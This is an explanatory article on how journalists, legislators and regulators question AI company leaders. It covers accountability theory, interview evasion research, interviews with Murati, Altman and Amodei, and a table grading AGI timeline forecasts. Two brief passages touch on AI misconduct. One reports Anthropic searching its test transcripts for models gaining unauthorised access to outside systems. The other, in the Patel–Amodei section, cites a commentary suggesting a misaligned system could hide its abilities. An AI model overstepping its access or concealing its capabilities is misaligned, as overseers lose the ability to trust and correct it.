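# Public accountability of AI company leaders: how journalists, legislators and regulators question them

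## What it means to hold AI company leaders to account

Public accountability of AI company leaders covers how journalists, legislators, regulators, courts and investors question the people who run the largest AI companies, and what can happen to those people as a result. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because they build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

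Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. This definition is rough, and each company has its own, which makes it harder to hold anyone to a statement about AGI. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as AGI.

AI company leaders hold no public office, yet several have said publicly that their industry is moving too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and the heads of rival companies broadly agreed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reviewed those statements and concluded that at most of the companies "an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". If that is right, asking questions is a large part of what the public can do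 to hold these leaders to account.

### Actors, forums and consequences

People use the word "accountability" loosely, often as a compliment. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrow definition that one can check against a real case. Under his definition, an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single journalist, a parliament or a court.

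Bovens wrote his definition with European officials and agencies in mind. Voters delegate power to a minister, at least indirectly, but they have not delegated any to the head of OpenAI. The definition still fits company leaders fairly well. Bovens points out that many forums, such as courts, never gave the actor its power, and that the obligation to explain can be informal, as it is at a press conference. Company leaders do differ in that their obligations are often weak, and they can often choose which ones to honour.

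The definition excludes much of what is often treated as accountability. The explanation has to go to a specific forum, the actor has to feel obliged to give it, and the forum has to be able to respond. An essay on a chief executive's own website meets none of these conditions, however candid it is. Neither does a system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. Bovens would call that transparency, which is useful because it gives a forum something to ask about, but doesn't replace the questioning. An interview in which the executive has picked the interviewer is a borderline case, because the executive faces questions but has little obligation to answer them.

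The most useful distinction for AI companies is between answerability and consequences. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself when asked. The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes it the first of three steps, followed by debate and judgement, then consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the third step is essential. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the actor must at least risk consequences, even if none follow, because otherwise it is only giving out information on its own terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree in discussing written records of who approved a risky AI decision. They argue that such a record provides answerability, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can't change anything.

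The press can't fine anyone, but this matters less than it might seem, for two reasons that Bovens gives. First, consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He cites the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose public career fell apart under bad publicity. Second, the consequences can come from someone other than the questioner. Many audit offices can expose waste but can't order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to apply the pressure. A newspaper is in much the same position when a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer picks up its story.

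Outsiders struggle to work out who did what in a large organisation, because many people contribute to what it does. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One common solution is to make the chief answer for everyone, as reporters and senators do when they question a chief executive. But the chief may not know what happened. Before the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A chief executive asked about the traffic in June could have honestly given a wrong answer.

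### What leaders claim, and why it is hard to check

Most of the claims that draw questions concern timelines, safety commitments or the business.

Timelines are hard to check because they concern the future, while accountability in Bovens's sense looks backwards. A forum can judge a forecast only once its date has passed, and by then the leader may have redefined the target or changed jobs. Some forecasts have no date at all. When Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, he told staff that he believed AGI was close at hand (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). It is hard to say what would prove that forecast wrong. The best evidence for or against a near date is the performance of models that the companies have not released, which outsiders can't examine.

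AI companies make safety commitments about which risks they will test for, what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and whom they will let in to inspect their work. These commitments are hard to check because the work happens inside the company. In his September 2026 statement, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to the same step. Anyone can confirm that the two men made this promise, but only people inside the companies can tell whether the evaluators see what employees see.

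Even a count of incidents depends on the company being willing to search its own files. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, it scanned roughly 141,000 of its own transcripts, which no journalist could have done. It found three cases and later raised the number to four. Promises to stop under certain conditions are even harder to check, since there may be nothing to observe until those conditions arise. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore count an answer as checkable only if it comes with a named person, a date, a number and a way of stopping that someone has used or tested.

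Commercial claims, about revenue, spending and what products can do, should be easy to check. An accountant can verify a revenue figure, for example, but a private company in the United States generally does not have to publish its accounts. For years, the public therefore knew the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from what the companies chose to say and what reporters could find out. For instance, the figure that Rosenbacke and colleagues use for Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026, is an estimate by the news site The Information.

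Stock market listings are changing this. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but the analyst Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla*, expects it to list in 2027. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have published accounts for years, but these cover such large businesses that it is often difficult to tell how much of the money comes from AI. Product claims are somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can try a product once it is on sale.

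### Five forums compared

The table outlines the position under US federal law. Most of the companies are based in the United States, and most of the formal questioning has taken place there.

| Forum | Can it compel an answer? | Is the answer under oath? | What is the penalty for a false one? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | No | No | None for the lie itself; loss of reputation, or a fraud case if the lie misled investors | Usually, unless the conversation is off the record |
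| Legislature | Yes, by subpoena, though most witnesses come by invitation | Only if the committee swears in the witness | Up to five years in prison for perjury; lying to a committee's investigation is a crime even without an oath | Open hearings, yes; closed meetings and staff interviews, no |
| Regulator | Yes, by subpoena or civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce | Usually, for formal testimony and written answers | Up to five years in prison | Rarely, until the agency sues or settles |
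| Court | Yes; a judge can fine or jail a witness who refuses | Yes | Up to five years in prison for perjury | Trial testimony, yes; pre-trial questioning, often not |
| Investors | Not to a particular question, but a listed company must disclose certain matters | No, though the chief executive signs or certifies the main filings | Investor lawsuits and fines; prison for deliberate fraud | Filings and earnings calls, yes; private pitches, no |

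The penalties are less of a threat than they appear for the claims that matter most here. To convict someone of perjury, a prosecutor has to prove that the person knowingly made a false statement of fact. "We expect AGI within three years" is an opinion about the future, so a prosecution over it would almost certainly fail. A knowingly false revenue figure for the last quarter could lead to a conviction. The law therefore constrains commercial claims most and timelines least, with safety commitments in between, depending on how specific they are. A witness who fears prosecution can also decline to answer, even under subpoena, by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

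Questioners can seldom compel AI company leaders to answer in public. A regulator can demand internal documents, but the public may not learn what was in them for years, if ever. Anyone can listen to a two-hour podcast with a chief executive, but the executive was free to decline the interview and to dodge questions. The main exception is a trial, where leaders can be made to testify in public.

A forum may also leave its powers unused. In September 2023 the Senate invited the heads of the AI companies to a closed-door meeting, although Congress could have summoned them. The executives loosely endorsed the idea of regulation, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported. The meeting barely qualifies as accountability by Bovens's test, because senators could not question them directly. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) recorded the criticism that followed, including a call from Senator Josh Hawley,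 a Republican, for the executives to testify in public.

Three years later, the roles had partly reversed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Amodei, Altman and Musk asking for more government oversight while President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and Congress hesitated to act, though Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before.

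### The leaders

Six people recur.

- Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is now its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run its daily operations since August 2026, so a question about Google's Gemini models may now belong to either of them.
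- Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. His AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported.
- Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.
- Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, leads Microsoft's AI division.

### Outline of events, 2022 to 2026

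- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- September 2023: Technology executives meet senators behind closed doors.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back within days.
- May 2024: A bipartisan Senate group recommends spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards.
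- January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- May 2025: AI executives, Altman among them, make what Axios (2025) called a hands-off pitch to the Senate.
- June 2026: SpaceX goes public.
- July 2026: An OpenAI audit brings out the significance of the Hugging Face breach.
- August 2026: Hassabis steps down as chief executive of Google DeepMind.
- Early September 2026: Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI.
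- Late September 2026: Trump hosts Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives at the White House, while the Speaker of the House promises "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.
- December 2026: OpenAI is still a private company.

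## How interviewers question AI executives

Interviewers can't compel an AI executive to answer. They control only the wording of the question and, if there is time, the follow-up. Sociologists and psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly using recordings of politicians. Executives may be somewhat easier to question. The psychologist Peter Bull compared five studies of televised interviews and found that politicians replied clearly to 39–46% of questions, while other guests replied clearly to 70–89%. But those other guests probably had less to lose than the head of a frontier developer, so the research on politicians is still a useful guide.

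### How the wording limits the answer

A question sets both a topic and a task, such as saying yes or no, and a guest can stay on the topic while avoiding the task. In *Questions in Broadcast Journalism*, the sociologist Steven Clayman (2007) gives the example of an interviewer who asked the British politician Edward Heath whether he liked his rival Harold Wilson. Heath replied that politics was about dealing with people, not liking them. The interviewer asked twice more in almost the same words, and Heath finally said that it remained to be seen. An executive who is asked "Is this model safe?" can likewise talk about safety for several minutes without saying yes or no.

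Interviewers often begin a question with a statement, which Clayman calls a preface. A preface gives background, but it can also rule out a stock reply. In 1989 a BBC interviewer reminded Margaret Thatcher that her government had promised to join the European exchange rate mechanism when the time was right. He added that people took this to mean never, and asked her to define the conditions. After that, she could hardly repeat the phrase. The technique should work well on AI executives, who also rely on stock phrases.

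A presupposition is something an interviewer takes for granted in asking a question. When a BBC interviewer asked the miners' leader Arthur Scargill about "your marxism", Scargill had to reject the label. A guest who disputes the premise of such a question may look evasive, but answering directly means accepting it. The question is fair if the premise is true and the interviewer can document it. If the premise is doubtful, the guest has a good excuse to argue about it and ignore the rest of the question.

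Some questions suggest one answer so strongly that guests stop treating them as questions. Bill Clinton, for example, answered a question that began "didn't you" by saying he disagreed. "How could you" is even stronger because it implies that there is no acceptable explanation. Interviewers who want to make a hostile point while staying neutral usually attribute it to someone else, such as critics or viewers.

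A follow-up question often reveals more than the original. *Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes a 1995 interview in which John Deutch, the US deputy secretary of defense, faced questions about whether chemical weapons had harmed American troops in the Gulf War. Deutch denied any "widespread" use. When asked about any use at all, he denied "offensive" use by Iraqi troops, and when asked about accidental exposure, he went back to "widespread". Each reply sounds like a denial on its own, but together they show that he was unwilling to deny exposure altogether.

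### Why people equivocate

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argued that the situation explains evasive answers more than character does, and that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, by Bavelas, Black and colleagues, reports a test of this at the Canadian Liberal Party's 1984 leadership convention. An interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the front-runner. Turner's supporters could say yes. Supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, had to choose between talking down their party and conceding a point to Turner.

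The Chrétien supporters answered less directly, and judges found it harder to tell whether they were giving their own opinion. They also took longer to start speaking, an average of 1.8 seconds compared with 0.75. The researchers analysed only 12 of their 38 interviews, which would be weak evidence by itself, but they had found the same pattern in earlier experiments. One Chrétien supporter said outright that the party couldn't win under Turner, so people in this bind are likely to equivocate but don't always do so.

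AI executives often have reason to evade a question. If a company has trained a model on copyrighted videos, for example, admitting it may help someone sue, and denying it would be a lie. An evasive answer is therefore only weak evidence of wrongdoing. It is stronger evidence that a direct answer could harm the company, which is a reason to keep asking.

### Types of evasion

In 2024, computer scientists published a scheme that sorts answers from political interviews into three categories. A clear reply has only one reasonable interpretation. An ambivalent reply has the form of an answer but can be interpreted in several ways. In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly withholds the information. The three categories are divided into nine types. In 2026, entrants in SemEval, a competition for language software, tried to detect these types automatically.

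The table adapts the definitions in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) and takes most of its examples from two interviews. In March 2024, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal questioned Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer (exchange in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI’s Mira Murati says she is “not sure” what videos used to train Sora*, 2024). In September 2025, the commentator Tucker Carlson interviewed Sam Altman (transcript in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*).

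| Category | Type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the requested information outright | Can the authorities obtain what a user typed? Altman: at present, yes |
| Ambivalent reply | Implicit | Leaves the listener to infer the answer | Is Altman comfortable with ChatGPT playing a part in killing? He compares it to a kitchen knife |
| Ambivalent reply | General | Replies too vaguely to be of use | What data trained Sora? Murati: publicly available and licensed data |
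| Ambivalent reply | Partial | Answers only part of the question | Who chose the model's moral rules, and whom did they consult? Altman answers only the part about consultation |
| Ambivalent reply | Deflection | Moves to a related point | Has OpenAI used copyrighted material without paying? Altman turns to what ChatGPT will reproduce |
| Ambivalent reply | Dodging | Ignores the question and changes the subject | Invented example: what data trained the model? The executive describes its new features |
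| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses openly | Did Shutterstock supply data? Murati won't go into the details |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | Professes not to know | Did OpenAI use YouTube videos? Murati isn't sure |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | Who made these decisions? Altman asks whether Carlson wants names |

These labels are matters of judgement. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a collection of 3,993 questions and answers from interviews with US presidents, and the people who labelled them often disagreed about the exact type. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the main difficulty for its program, which came eighth among 40 teams, was telling ambivalent replies from clear ones.

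In the part of the collection used to train software, 59% of the presidents' answers were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and only 10% were clear non-replies. An ambivalent reply can damage accountability more than an open refusal, because the audience may not notice that the question hasn't been fully answered.

### Interview formats

| Format | Time | Preparation | Editing | Chance of follow-up |
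|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long podcast | Often one to three hours | Specialist hosts may read for days | Usually light; many hosts publish a transcript | High, if the host wants to press |
| Broadcast interview | Minutes on air, sometimes from a much longer recording | A team does research; the two sides may negotiate topics | Heavy, unless the interview is live | Moderate; the clock favours the guest |
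| Live stage event | Usually under an hour | The organiser has invited the guest and may share themes | None in the room | Moderate; pressing a guest in front of an audience is awkward |
| Questions in a corridor | Seconds | The reporter prepares one question; the executive may be off guard | The reporter picks the quotation | Low; the executive can keep walking |

Editing can work against the public, since producers may cut the third repetition of a question, which is often the most telling part. It can also help by adding facts that emerge later. Some outlets now also release a longer version. In June 2026 Bloomberg released a 70-minute cut of Emily Chang's interview with Dario Amodei, listed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Live events avoid the editing problem, and some organisers publish them in full. The economist Tyler Cowen questioned Sam Altman on stage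 at a conference in October 2025 and released the video and a full transcript as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

Clayman writes that broadcasters and guests often negotiate before an interview which topics can be raised, and that they almost never mention this on air. An audience that hears no question about a lawsuit therefore can't tell whether the interviewer forgot to ask or agreed not to.

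In Clayman's work, the news conference is the closest parallel to questioning in a corridor. The speaker chooses who asks next, and a reporter may get only one turn. Reporters therefore ask several questions at once, which lets the speaker choose which to answer. In 1993 a reporter asked Clinton whether he would go to Moscow for a summit, whether he had spoken to President Boris Yeltsin and whether going would entangle the United States in a power struggle. Clinton directly answered only the question about speaking to Yeltsin. A reporter in a corridor is probably better off asking one short question that an executive can answer yes or no, or visibly refuse to answer.

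### Joanna Stern and Mira Murati, March 2024

Stern began by asking what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, its video generator. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. Most of the internet is publicly available, so her answer did little to identify the sources, and it left unclear whether OpenAI had permission to use the publicly available data.

Stern then named possible sources one at a time. When she asked about YouTube, Murati said, "I'm actually not sure about that." On Facebook and Instagram, Murati said that videos might be in the data if they were publicly available, but that she wasn't confident. Stern next asked about Shutterstock, which licenses stock images and video, adding that she knew OpenAI had a deal with the company. It would have been hard for Murati to profess ignorance after that, and she said instead that she wouldn't go into the details.

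After the interview, Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, confirmed that the licensed data included material from Shutterstock, and Stern put this in the finished piece. The public did not learn whether OpenAI had used YouTube, only that Murati would not rule it out. Fortune (2024) also reported that Murati could say only that the data was publicly available or licensed.

Murati may not have known, given the problem of many hands. But she could have found out, and the later confirmation about Shutterstock shows that OpenAI could check and release at least some facts. A reporter's natural next step would be to put the YouTube question in writing with a deadline, because a company that still has no answer after a week is choosing not to give one.

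Stern's questions worked because they were short and specific and contained nothing to dispute. The evasion itself then became news, which Clayman lists among the risks of not answering. In *OpenAI’s Lies and Half-Truths*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected the reactions, including one that called the interview "a master class in how NOT to answer an obvious question". Stern herself invited people to watch it for the "non-answers". Another commentator told people to watch Murati blink, which is much less useful because, on Bavelas's account, visible discomfort would show only that the question put her in a difficult position.

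### Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman, September 2025

Carlson got his best result by repeatedly asking Altman who had decided on the moral rules that ChatGPT follows. He first asked how OpenAI had chosen the rules, and Altman pointed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Carlson asked who had decided what went into it and whom they had consulted. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. When Carlson asked again who had made the decisions, Altman said that he didn't like to "dox our team" (publicly identify its members), but that "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me". He added that he or the board could overrule them.

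Within a few minutes, Carlson had got Altman to go from citing a document to naming himself as the person with the power to change it. An obvious follow-up was whether Altman had ever used that power, and over what. Carlson instead brought up Altman's age and asked whether he lay in bed thinking that the future of the world depended on his judgement.

In another exchange, which resembles the Deutch interview, Carlson asked Altman whether he would allow governments to use his technology to kill people. Altman answered a narrower question, saying OpenAI would not build attack drones. Carlson then asked whether the technology would be part of the decision to kill. Altman said he didn't know how the military used ChatGPT but suspected that many people in the military asked it for advice. When Carlson pressed him on whether he was comfortable with this, Altman said he didn't know exactly how to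 feel.

Altman also said it would be reasonable for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young user talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents. This would be a change of policy, and he presented it as his thinking, not as the company's final position. A prepared statement would probably have left it out until OpenAI had decided.

Carlson's question about copyright went worse. He asked whether OpenAI had ever taken copyrighted material without paying for it. Altman replied that it trained on publicly available information, the same phrase Murati had used eighteen months earlier, then talked about how cautious ChatGPT is in reproducing songs. Carlson could have used the phrase to preface a follow-up: "Your company says that it trains on publicly available data. Much of that is under copyright. Have you paid the owners?" Instead, he moved on to Suchir Balaji, a former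 OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who, Carlson said, "wound up murdered".

Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* reports that the authorities ruled Balaji's death in November 2024 a suicide, while his mother alleges murder. Altman immediately rejected the premise. Carlson then attributed the accusation to the mother, saying she believed Altman had ordered the killing. Altman asked whether Carlson believed it himself. Carlson said he was not accusing Altman of anything, but also that Balaji "was definitely murdered". The two men argued about the evidence for some time. Carlson never returned to payment for copyrighted work, leaving unexamined Balaji's allegation about OpenAI's conduct, which Altman was in a position to address.

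Press coverage can also reward the less useful questions. Carlson told Altman that he was looking for the "angst filled" version of him, and Altman obliged by saying that he hadn't slept well since ChatGPT's launch. *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) used that line as its headline. When Carlson asked what worried him, Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT and then kill themselves. This was 10% of a worldwide figure of 15,000, based on the assumption that about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, rather than a count from OpenAI's records.

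### Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, February 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Amodei three years earlier, opened the interview by asking what had changed most since then. Amodei replied that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is wide for a three-year period, because a forecast that was off by two years would have missed most of what happened.

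Patel then compared the present with what Amodei had predicted in their earlier conversation, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview. They also discussed whether AGI had already arrived, and Amodei said it had not. He said everyone would know if anyone had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a very large number of highly capable AIs working together. The commentary disputes this, because a company could build such a system and keep it secret, or the system could be capable and misaligned enough to hide its abilities.

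Amodei thus denied on the record that AGI existed in February 2026 and gave a rough test for recognising it. The test is weak because it has no number or date and depends on what the public can see. A more precise follow-up would have been to ask which result, on which task, would convince him that the geniuses had arrived.

### The case for friendly interviews

Patel is an informed and generally sympathetic interviewer. There is a good argument for interviews of this kind, though critics often dismiss them as publicity. If people equivocate because direct answers are risky, an interviewer who reduces the risk should get plainer answers. A specialist can also recognise vague answers, and has time to go into details that a general reporter would skip. For example, Patel politely asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was imminent. The question tested a forecast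 against the company's spending, and an interviewer needs to know the business to think of it.

Friendly interviewers also get repeat interviews, so they can draw on an executive's earlier answers. By October 2025 the business newsletter Stratechery had interviewed Altman three times. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the host says he makes the transcripts public because he treats these conversations like interviews with the head of a listed company. Anyone, including a hostile reporter, can then compare Altman's statements from year to year.

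Sympathetic interviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid questions that might upset the guest, and those are often the ones that matter for accountability. Some hosts also have money at stake in the industry. A sympathetic interview is therefore useful for learning how a system works or how an executive reasons, but it is unlikely to reveal misconduct. Even a friendly interview can become tense, though. Altman gave one of his sharpest replies to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had asked about OpenAI's spending.

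In these interviews, persistence with a specific question mattered more than a hostile tone. Stern wasn't hostile at all, and Carlson learned most when he calmly repeated a question and least when he made an accusation he couldn't prove.

### A test for a checkable answer

Persistence helps only if the interviewer knows what would count as an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote their four-part test for questions about who controls AI systems, and they define each part strictly:

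- **A named decision owner.** This must be a person with defined authority. A committee or a job title won't do.
- **A date.** The answer gives the day on which the arrangement took effect, or will take effect.
- **A number.** It must be something that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.
- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** A test needs an independent observer. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the company can pass by admitting it.

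They want anyone who publishes an answer lacking one of these to label it a non-answer. The rule is strict, but it guards against replies that a communications team could write without knowing any facts. It also avoids rewarding companies for a high number of stops, which might only mean that no one catches problems until a late stage.

Altman's answer to Carlson about moral rules meets only the first requirement. He named himself and said he could overrule his staff, but he gave no date or number and didn't describe any time he had done so.

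Consider a vague question that any executive can answer at length: "How seriously do you take safety when you release a model?" An interviewer could rewrite it as follows:

"Who at your company can stop the release of a model, and when did that person get the authority? In the past twelve months, how many release decisions did someone challenge, and how many changed as a result? Has that person ever stopped a release, or tested the power with an outside observer present, and if not, will you say so?"

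An adequate answer could be very short. The executive might name the person who can stop a release, say that they have had that authority since March, report that staff challenged four decisions and changed one, and admit that nobody has yet used or tested the power to stop a release. This wouldn't prove that the company is safe, and the executive could be lying, but the answer is specific enough for an employee, a regulator or another reporter to contradict any part of it.

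Like all bundled questions, the rewritten question lets the executive answer only the easiest part. On a podcast, the interviewer should ask the parts one at a time and wait for each answer. A reporter in a corridor has to pick one part, and might do best with "Who has ever stopped one of your releases?"

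## Questions about when powerful AI will arrive

The leaders of frontier developers regularly say when they expect AI to match or overtake people, and by December 2026 most of their dates fell between 2027 and 2029. Questioners can make a forecast checkable by getting the leader to say exactly what will happen and how likely it is. Two well-known forecasts have reached their target dates, one by Dario Amodei about AI-written code and one by Sam Altman about an "automated AI research intern". People still argue about both, mainly because neither man said beforehand what would count as his forecast coming true.

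### What the leaders have forecast

Shane Legg, DeepMind's third co-founder, has the longest forecasting record. In 2009, before DeepMind existed, he published a probability curve for human-level AI that peaked in the mid-2020s and had a mean of about 2028, as AIgazine reported. He repeated the forecast in 2011. More recently he has used a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave this a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

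Legg may have both raised the probability and moved the deadline a year earlier, because "by 2028" can include 2028 itself, while "before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027.

Demis Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have moved less than the headlines suggest. In 2025 he said it was "probably like 3-5 years away", meaning 2028 to 2030, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that collects and grades forecasts. In October 2026 he said two to three years, meaning late 2028 to late 2029. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reported this as a cut, and Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). But compared with his 2025 remark, the early end of his range has hardly moved, and only the late end has come closer. He has also given a range of five to ten years,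 which is listed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades predictions. Interviewers who want to know whether Hassabis has changed his mind should ask him for a calendar year.

The table adds forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei's 2023 remark comes from Marcus's *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, and his January 2026 forecast comes from Fortune (2026). His March 2025 forecasts are in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Kellogg (2025) reproduced Altman's October 2025 post in *Bluesky Thread*. The other quotations are in *2025 in AI predictions*.

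| Date | Who | Forecast | Definition given | Probability given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, repeated 2011 | Legg | Most likely mid-2020s; mean about 2028 | Human-level AI | A full curve, passing 50% by the late 2020s | Open |
| August 2023 | Amodei | "That could happen in two or three years" | Seems like a "generally well-educated human" in an hour's conversation | None ("could") | Disputed |
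| 2024 | Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | None | "Probably" | Missed |
| 2025 | Musk | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | "Smarter than any human at anything" | "For sure" | Due on 31 December 2026; not met so far |
| 2025 | Altman | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | None | "Probably" | Open until January 2029 |
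| 2025 | Hassabis | "Probably like 3-5 years away" | Can invent its own scientific hypotheses | "Probably" | Open |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities | None ("expect") | Due within months |
| March 2025 | Amodei | "In three to six months" AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | None | None ("I think") | Missed |
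| March 2025 | Amodei | AI "may" be writing practically all code within a year | None | None ("may") | Impossible to score |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Nobel-level AI in two, three or "maybe four years" | Can do any remote work that people do | "70 or 80 percent" | Open until March 2029 |
| October 2025 | Altman | "An automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | None in the post | None ("We may totally fail") | OpenAI declared it met |
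| October 2025 | Altman | "A true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | None in the post | None | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work in six to twelve months | None | None ("may") | Due by January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | None | Open |
| November 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI before 2028 | Does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% | Open until the end of 2027 |

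Only Legg and Amodei attached numbers to any of these forecasts, and Amodei did so only once.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made his most quoted forecast as an aside, when Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him about jobs. Using programming as an example, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and Froman didn't ask him to clarify. Froman's next question was a joke about whether everyone would be useless, and he soon moved on to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

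Some coverage overstated the certainty of Amodei's forecast. He had said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in a year. Fortune (2025) quoted this correctly in its article, but misreported him in the photo caption as saying that AI *will* be writing all code by then.

When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. This was a weak check, since Claude can't count the lines in Anthropic's codebase. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense", and called the number of lines a poor measure.

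The most careful check was Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which came out a little over seven months after the forecast. Redwood, an AI safety group, generously assumed that Amodei meant only Anthropic's code. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that employees merged into the company's shared codebase, and it judged the forecast wrong. A few teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have come close if the count included throwaway scripts. Redwood relied on public statements and conversations with employees rather than access to the code, so its 50% is a rough estimate.

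By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several articles reported only the first statement. Redwood was more troubled by this than by the missed forecast, because Anthropic's safety plans depend partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

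Anthropic has since published figures that use roughly Redwood's measure. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was above 90% by November. So for Anthropic's own code, Amodei's forecast seems to have come true between 14 and 20 months after he made it, not in the three to six months he predicted. Redwood's guess of nine to fifteen months was probably a bit early too.

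The informal figures were less reliable. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune. The official figure four months later was "more than 80%". Cherny may have been counting differently, but the gap supports Redwood's advice to trust precise written claims, such as those in a system card, more than remarks in interviews and posts.

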